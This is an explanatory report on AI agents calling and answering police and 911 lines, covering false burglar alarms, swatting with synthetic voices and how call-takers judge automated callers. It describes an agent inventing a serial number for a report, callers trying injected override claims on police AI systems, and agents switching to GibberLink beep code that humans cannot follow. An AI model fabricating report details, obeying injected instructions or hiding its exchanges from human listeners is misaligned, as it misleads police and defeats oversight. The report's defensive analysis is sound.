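AI increasingly answers calls to non-emergency lines. In Lake County, Indiana, where the 911 center is badly short of staff, an AI call-taker called AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Moody (2026) reports in *Carolina Curious* that Yadkin County was the first in North Carolina to use AVA. WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Brown County, Wisconsin, whose center took about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025, began using AVA, supplied by the company Aurelian, in October. The center's director said the change would not affect staffing levels.

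Police in Colorado Springs launched an AI agent for non-emergency calls in September (Smith, 2026, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*). Boulder's police announced one named Ashley, based on technology from the police supplier Axon (Ankeney, 2026, *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*). Salt Lake County's agent was due to start on December 4 (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*). These systems don't replace the people who answer 911.

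In the simplest case, a man's agent calls an automated line to report a stolen bicycle, the two machines exchange the details, and the man gets a report number without taking up a dispatcher's time.

Mistakes are harder to catch, however, because no human hears the exchange. If the man's agent doesn't know the bicycle's serial number and invents one, the police system may record it. A clerk might have noticed the agent hesitate or asked the man to turn the bicycle over and look. The agent should therefore send him the finished report to check, and the police should mark it as coming from an AI until he confirms it.

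The call may also turn into an emergency. If the man types "I think he's still in the garage" during the call, his agent has to pass that on immediately, and the police system has to transfer the call to a dispatcher. Centers probably test their systems with frightened or confused people, whose voices offer some warning. They should also test them with calls from agents, because an agent's voice gives no such warning.

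Someone could also use an agent to manipulate the system. Language models sometimes follow instructions given during a conversation, so a caller might try claims such as "your supervisor has marked this as a priority". An agent can try hundreds of versions in a night, which few human pranksters would have the patience to do. A center can limit the damage by having a dispatcher approve anything that would send an officer.

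Two AI agents on a call don't need to use speech. In February 2025, two engineers demonstrated GibberLink, which lets AI voice agents switch to a faster code of beeps once they recognize each other. The code saves time, but a dispatcher who joins the call can't understand it, and neither can a person who later disputes the report and listens to the recording. An online form would be even faster and would leave a record that everyone can read.

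A center that will let its AI talk to other AIs can announce this publicly, which gives the advance consent that the robocall rule may require. It could limit its consent to lines that software answers, to keep agents with routine questions away from its dispatchers.

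## Whether a call-taker should believe an automated caller

Trust is how strongly a call-taker believes a caller, while trustworthiness is how often that kind of caller is right. The two don't always match. A call-taker may doubt a careful AI agent because a synthetic voice fooled her last week, or believe a careless one because it sounds calm and gives the address promptly.

A call-taker usually can't ignore a report just because she doubts it. In February 2006, a five-year-old boy in Detroit called 911 because his mother had collapsed. The operator thought he was playing with the phone, and his mother died. A jury later convicted the operator of willful neglect of duty. Jeremy DeMar of Intrado, which sells 911 technology, advises centers in Contact Center Pipeline (2026) that the safest course with a suspicious call is often to send responders and tell them what seems wrong with the call.

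Whether a center should send help depends on how likely the report is to be true and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a real emergency is R times as harmful as sending help for nothing, sending help does less harm on average whenever the chance that the report is true exceeds 1 ÷ (R + 1). For a cardiac arrest, R might be 50, so an ambulance should go if the chance is above about 2%. For a burglary, R might be 10, which gives a threshold of about 9%. These ratios are invented, and a wasted trip does more harm on a busy night, but they illustrate why police could reasonably stop answering alarms that are right 3% of the time, while an ambulance service should keep responding to reports that are just as likely to be true.

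### The record of burglar alarms

Burglar alarms have been calling the police longer than any other widely used machine. When one goes off, a monitoring company typically calls the owner, then calls the police if nobody answers or whoever answers gives the wrong code.

Between 94% and 99% of police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms, according to Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan's *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (2020). The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms* reports that American police responded to about 36 million alarms in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion. The usual causes of false alarms are wrongly entered codes, pets, and badly chosen or installed equipment.

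Newer figures are no better. Seattle's 911 center received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, and police confirmed a related crime in fewer than 4% of them, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false* reports that 39 of Pittsburgh's nearly 9,100 alarm calls that year (about 0.4%) led to a police report. Only six of those (about 0.07% of all calls) involved a real alarm, a break-in or a suspect nearby.

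Some police departments responded by formally lowering the priority of alarms, while others broadcast a general alert and let officers decide whether to go. By 2000, Salt Lake City's police took an average of 40 minutes to reach an alarm. Blackstone and colleagues also cite a study of California cities in which 16,000 alarm responses produced eight arrests. Slow responses probably reduced the number of arrests, because a burglar will usually have left within 40 minutes.

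### Verified response, permits and fines

Under a policy called verified response, police go to a burglar alarm only after a guard, a camera or a witness has confirmed signs of a break-in. Other cities keep sending officers but require permits and fine owners for repeated false alarms. Verified response has generally reduced false alarm calls much more than permits and fines have. American City & County's *Police Response To False Alarms Rings Up Alarming Cost* gives figures for Eugene, Oregon, and the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist* describes the results of penalties.

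| City | Change | Effect on alarm calls or responses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | Verified response, 2004 | Down 97% in two years | Blackstone and colleagues |
| Eugene | Similar policy, 2002 | Down 93% from one six-month period to the next | American City & County |
| Salt Lake City | Verified response, 2000 | Down 92% in two years | Blackstone and colleagues |
| Dallas | Verified response, 2006 | Down 45% in one year | Blackstone and colleagues |
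| Los Angeles | Penalties for two false alarms a year, 2004 | Down 21% | Los Angeles Times |
| Broomfield, Colorado | Verified response with few fines, 2004 | Down 7% in two years | Blackstone and colleagues |

In Los Angeles, the share of alarm calls that were false stayed at 96%, so the penalties reduced the number of calls but didn't make the remaining ones more believable. The effect of fines tends to fade, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, and some cities collect only about 60% of them. The Associated Press (2014) reported that alarm calls in Austin, which charged fees and fines, fell gradually between 2008 and 2012 and then rose again.

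Salt Lake City has the best data on response times. Officers took an average of 12 minutes 4 seconds to reach the most urgent calls in 2000 and 5 minutes 32 seconds in 2002, even though the city had fewer patrol officers. Blackstone and colleagues think verified response contributed but don't claim to have proved it. Their figures warrant caution because 2000 was unusually slow, and officers still took more than 11 minutes in 2001, when alarm responses had already fallen by 90%. They suggest the department needed time to adapt, but wider highways may also have helped.

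The effect on burglary is more disputed. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of similar cities and estimated that burglaries were 26% lower under the policy. An article in SDM, an alarm-industry trade magazine, objected that burglaries of properties with alarms rose 25% in the first two years. Both figures could be right, because total burglaries in the city also rose between 2000 and 2002 before falling well below their earlier level.

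Verified response remained rare for years, partly because alarm companies lobbied against it. An industry coalition quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Verified Response Successful in Recent Study* counted fewer than 30 of the country's 18,000 police departments using it. Seattle adopted it on October 1, 2024. Its police now require audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness before they send anyone, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*.

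### Would AI agents go the same way?

Like an alarm company, the maker of an AI agent doesn't pay for the half hour an officer wastes on a false report, and it may fear a lawsuit if it fails to report a real emergency. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that some alarm companies skip required checks for that reason.

But an agent can find out much more than a motion sensor. In the earlier base-rate example, asking the user and then having a person review the answer raised the share of real emergencies from under 1% to 75%. Alarm companies already make a similar check by trying two of the owner's phone numbers before calling the police, which cuts calls to the police by roughly 25% to 40%. An agent that skipped these checks could easily make false calls as often as a burglar alarm does.

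Seattle and Salt Lake City treat panic alarms differently from motion sensors because a person has to press the button. By that reasoning, a 911 center should more readily believe a call that a user told an agent to make than one the agent made unprompted. But in 2001, most of Salt Lake City's remaining 898 alarm responses were to false panic, robbery and duress alarms, and only five of the 898 were valid. People can press a button by accident, and a user can give an agent a careless instruction, which is another reason for the agent to check with the user before it dials.

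One maker's unreliable agents could easily make call-takers distrust another maker's agents. Suppose Acme's agents make 100 emergency calls a month in a county, of which 80 are real, while a rival's agents make 900, of which 45 are real. If the agents identify themselves only as "an AI", a call-taker will find that 125 of the 1,000 calls, or 12.5%, are real. That is still enough to justify an ambulance under the earlier ratio, but she will probably trust Acme's calls far less than she should.

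Acme would then get little benefit from paying for human review, and might stop. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars in 1970. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling. Police rules on burglar alarms have often treated companies the same regardless of their records, as Seattle's does. To avoid this with AI agents, 911 centers need to know which company's agent is calling and keep a separate count for each company from the start.

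### Synthetic voices in swatting

Call-takers have another reason to distrust machines. Swatters increasingly use AI-generated voices and sound effects to make false reports convincing, according to *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026).

Swatting calls have used computer-generated voices for at least several years. A Telegram account called Torswats reportedly sold such calls and posted recordings of them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* lists schools, homes, businesses and police departments among the account's reported targets, and some of the calls led to lockdowns or armed responses. The voice software has not been identified, so it may have been an ordinary text-to-speech program rather than a modern AI model.

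*Wired* reported in 2024 that Alan Filion, a California teenager, was suspected of running Torswats. Filion made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. The Department of Justice quotes a post in which he said he had turned swatting into a business. He received four years in prison for making threats across state lines, which is a crime whether or not the voice is human.

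Human callers have done worse damage. In December 2017, a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, killed an unarmed man at his front door after Tyler Barriss falsely reported a hostage-taking there. Fortune (2019) reported that Barriss received 20 years in prison for that call and dozens of other false calls and threats, and that the local prosecutor declined to charge the officer.

The scale of swatting is uncertain. According to Fox News, a former FBI agent estimated that incidents rose from 400 in 2011 to more than 1,000 in 2019. The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year* states that the FBI began collecting reports in May 2023 and soon had more than 550. But a separate database listed more than 770 cases at schools alone in 2023, so the FBI's total almost certainly missed many. These figures don't separate synthetic voices from human ones, so they can't show how much AI has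 added to swatting.

DeMar recommends training call-takers early and often to alert a supervisor when a call seems wrong. He also wants states to collect reports of false calls so that centers can learn from each other. Software can check whether the stated location fits the call's data and suggest follow-up questions. DeMar's company may benefit if centers buy such software, but he doesn't want software alone to decide whether a call is genuine.

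In an August 2026 notice, the FBI listed warning signs of swatting, including an internet phone number, a caller who sounds calm or scripted, vague answers, and an emergency that nobody else has reported. A call from Paul Vance's agent would show nearly all of them. The agent speaks evenly over an internet line, it can't say whether Vance is breathing, and nobody else has called because he is alone.

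The FBI says to consider the signs together and in context. That should help Vance, because swatters typically report shootings, bombs or hostages to bring armed police, while his agent is asking for an ambulance. When an unconfirmed report involves violence, the center can tell officers that the report's only source is an AI agent, so they look for other signs of trouble before forcing a door.

### Telling a synthetic voice from a human one

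A call-taker can't reliably detect a synthetic voice by ear. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged whether recordings were real or fake. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the real voices. In a 2021 version of the game, both figures were about 73%. Fakes from commercial voice services were the hardest to spot, and players identified 61.3% of them.

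Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. Better fakes could also explain part of the change, because when fakes sound more human, listeners can keep catching the same share only by rejecting more real voices. Whatever the cause, players mistook more than a third of the real recordings for fakes.

Listeners did worse in smaller experiments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports a study of voices cloned with a commercial system, in which people were correct about 60% of the time. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. The listeners detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict.

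*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used short scam calls, which are closer to a false 911 report. The 22 participants correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, often with moderate or high confidence. Most participants mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. The study is very small, and the human recordings may have sounded artificial because they came from two people reading scripts.

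Unlike these listeners, a call-taker can ask the speaker questions, but she also hears a compressed telephone signal and has other work to do. Practice may not help her much. Müller and Choong's players got immediate feedback, but their accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than 15.

Even a fairly accurate listener would wrongly suspect many people, because most 911 callers are human. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 callers have a synthetic voice. A call-taker as accurate as Müller and Choong's players would correctly suspect seven of them and wrongly suspect nearly 3,600 people. The researchers' detection software was right 94.5% of the time. At that accuracy, it would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 550 people. About half the recordings in the game were fake, while very few 911 callers are. A call-taker would therefore probably suspect fewer callers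 than the players did, but she would also miss more of the synthetic ones.

The voice is also weak evidence of whether the report is true, because Barriss lied in his own voice and a woman who types into a speech program can give an accurate report.

### A frightened person taken for a machine

People in real danger can sound artificial. Someone in shock may speak in a flat voice, and a caller who is translating in her head may pause in odd places. A poor mobile connection can clip words so that they sound like bad speech software. If call-takers learn to associate these signs with swatting, the people most likely to suffer are those who already have trouble making themselves understood.

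Deaf people have long faced a similar problem when they call through a relay service. Many people hang up because they mistake the relay operator for a telemarketer, and in its consumer guidance the FCC asks them not to. The Detroit operator similarly mistook a frightened child for a prankster. In each case the listener judged the call by how it sounded before finding out what the caller needed, though neither example involves a person mistaken for AI.

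Cases of 911 callers mistaken for AI may be hard to find in a center's records. A call-taker who hangs up on a suspected machine would probably log the call as a prank or nuisance, and nobody would correct the entry unless the caller complained or died. Centers could look for these errors by reviewing a sample of calls logged this way and calling the numbers back.

A call-taker who suspects the caller is a machine should ask for the address and what happened, as she would on any other call. If she still needs to know whether the caller is a person, she can ask, as an IRS employee should do before hanging up. The answer may change her next question, but she shouldn't end the call only because the voice sounds automated.

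### Surveys about AI and 911

Most surveys are about AI that answers or helps with emergency calls. EMS1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout* describes a survey published by Carbyne and NENA in June 2025, in which many center leaders saw AI as a way to cope with burnout and system failures. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes a survey of 1,379 emergency center staff. Both articles give a 74% vacancy figure, so this is probably the same survey. These staff were thinking of tools that their own center would choose and control, and they might feel very differently about a stranger's software calling them.

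The public may not know how much 911 centers already use AI. Answering Service Care, a company that sells call-answering services, surveyed 2,000 Americans between March 8 and July 8, 2025. The Miami Herald reports that 16% believed AI was already answering 911 calls in place of dispatchers without saying so. That figure doesn't measure whether people would accept the practice.

*Supporting Callers' Needs in Crisis* (Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues, 2026) examines what people need when they call 911 about a medical emergency. Callers had trouble giving someone else's medical history, and the researchers saw a possible role for AI in triage and translation. An agent with the patient's list of medicines could help with the medical history, but callers might not want it to make the call.

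These findings don't show whether call-takers would believe an AI agent that called 911. To find out, researchers should ask call-takers separately about an agent whose user asked for help and an agent that decided to call on its own. They should also ask what the call-takers would do next, since a call-taker may say she distrusts AI but still send an ambulance.

### What would make an AI caller credible

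Call-takers could judge an automated caller better from a published accuracy record than from a general impression of AI. Police can already publish each alarm company's false alarm rate, although the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that this takes a lot of administrative work. For AI agents, the 911 center would have to report what responders found, because an agent's maker often can't know whether a call was justified. The record should list delegated and unprompted calls separately, because accuracy on one kind is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

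A short record of accurate calls is weak evidence that an automated caller is reliable. If a company's first 20 emergency calls were all real, its true rate of false calls could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The company would need about 300 calls without a false one to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, and a major update to the AI model would weaken that evidence. The company could also have a perfect record because its agent called only when the emergency was obvious, so it should publish the emergencies its agent missed, as far as it can find them.

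The record has to belong to a named company that is responsible for the calls. Some cities bill alarm companies for permits and fines, so officials deal with a few firms instead of thousands of alarm owners. Seattle also requires monitoring companies to hold an annual license. An AI agent's maker could register with 911 centers in the same way. Since a swatter can claim to be a registered company's agent, the center needs to check the company's name through the telephone network or a members-only data link.

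A call-taker should also be able to reach a person, preferably someone near the patient. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that alarm owners may be out of town when the alarm company calls and not know whether anyone has broken in.

Evidence sent with the call can also help if it indicates whether the emergency is real. Some alarm companies have an operator listen to live sound from the building before calling the police, but police in four places found that 80% to 96% of those alarms were false. Video has worked better because it can show a person climbing through a window. For Vance, the watch's movement record might show whether he took it off, but live video from his neighbor's phone would be better. AI can fabricate recordings, so live video in which the call-taker can ask the neighbor to move the camera is more convincing than a saved clip.

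A center shouldn't require such evidence before sending an ambulance. Under verified response, a homeowner may lose a television while a guard drives over to check, but if Vance's heart has stopped, he could die while his neighbor looks for her key.
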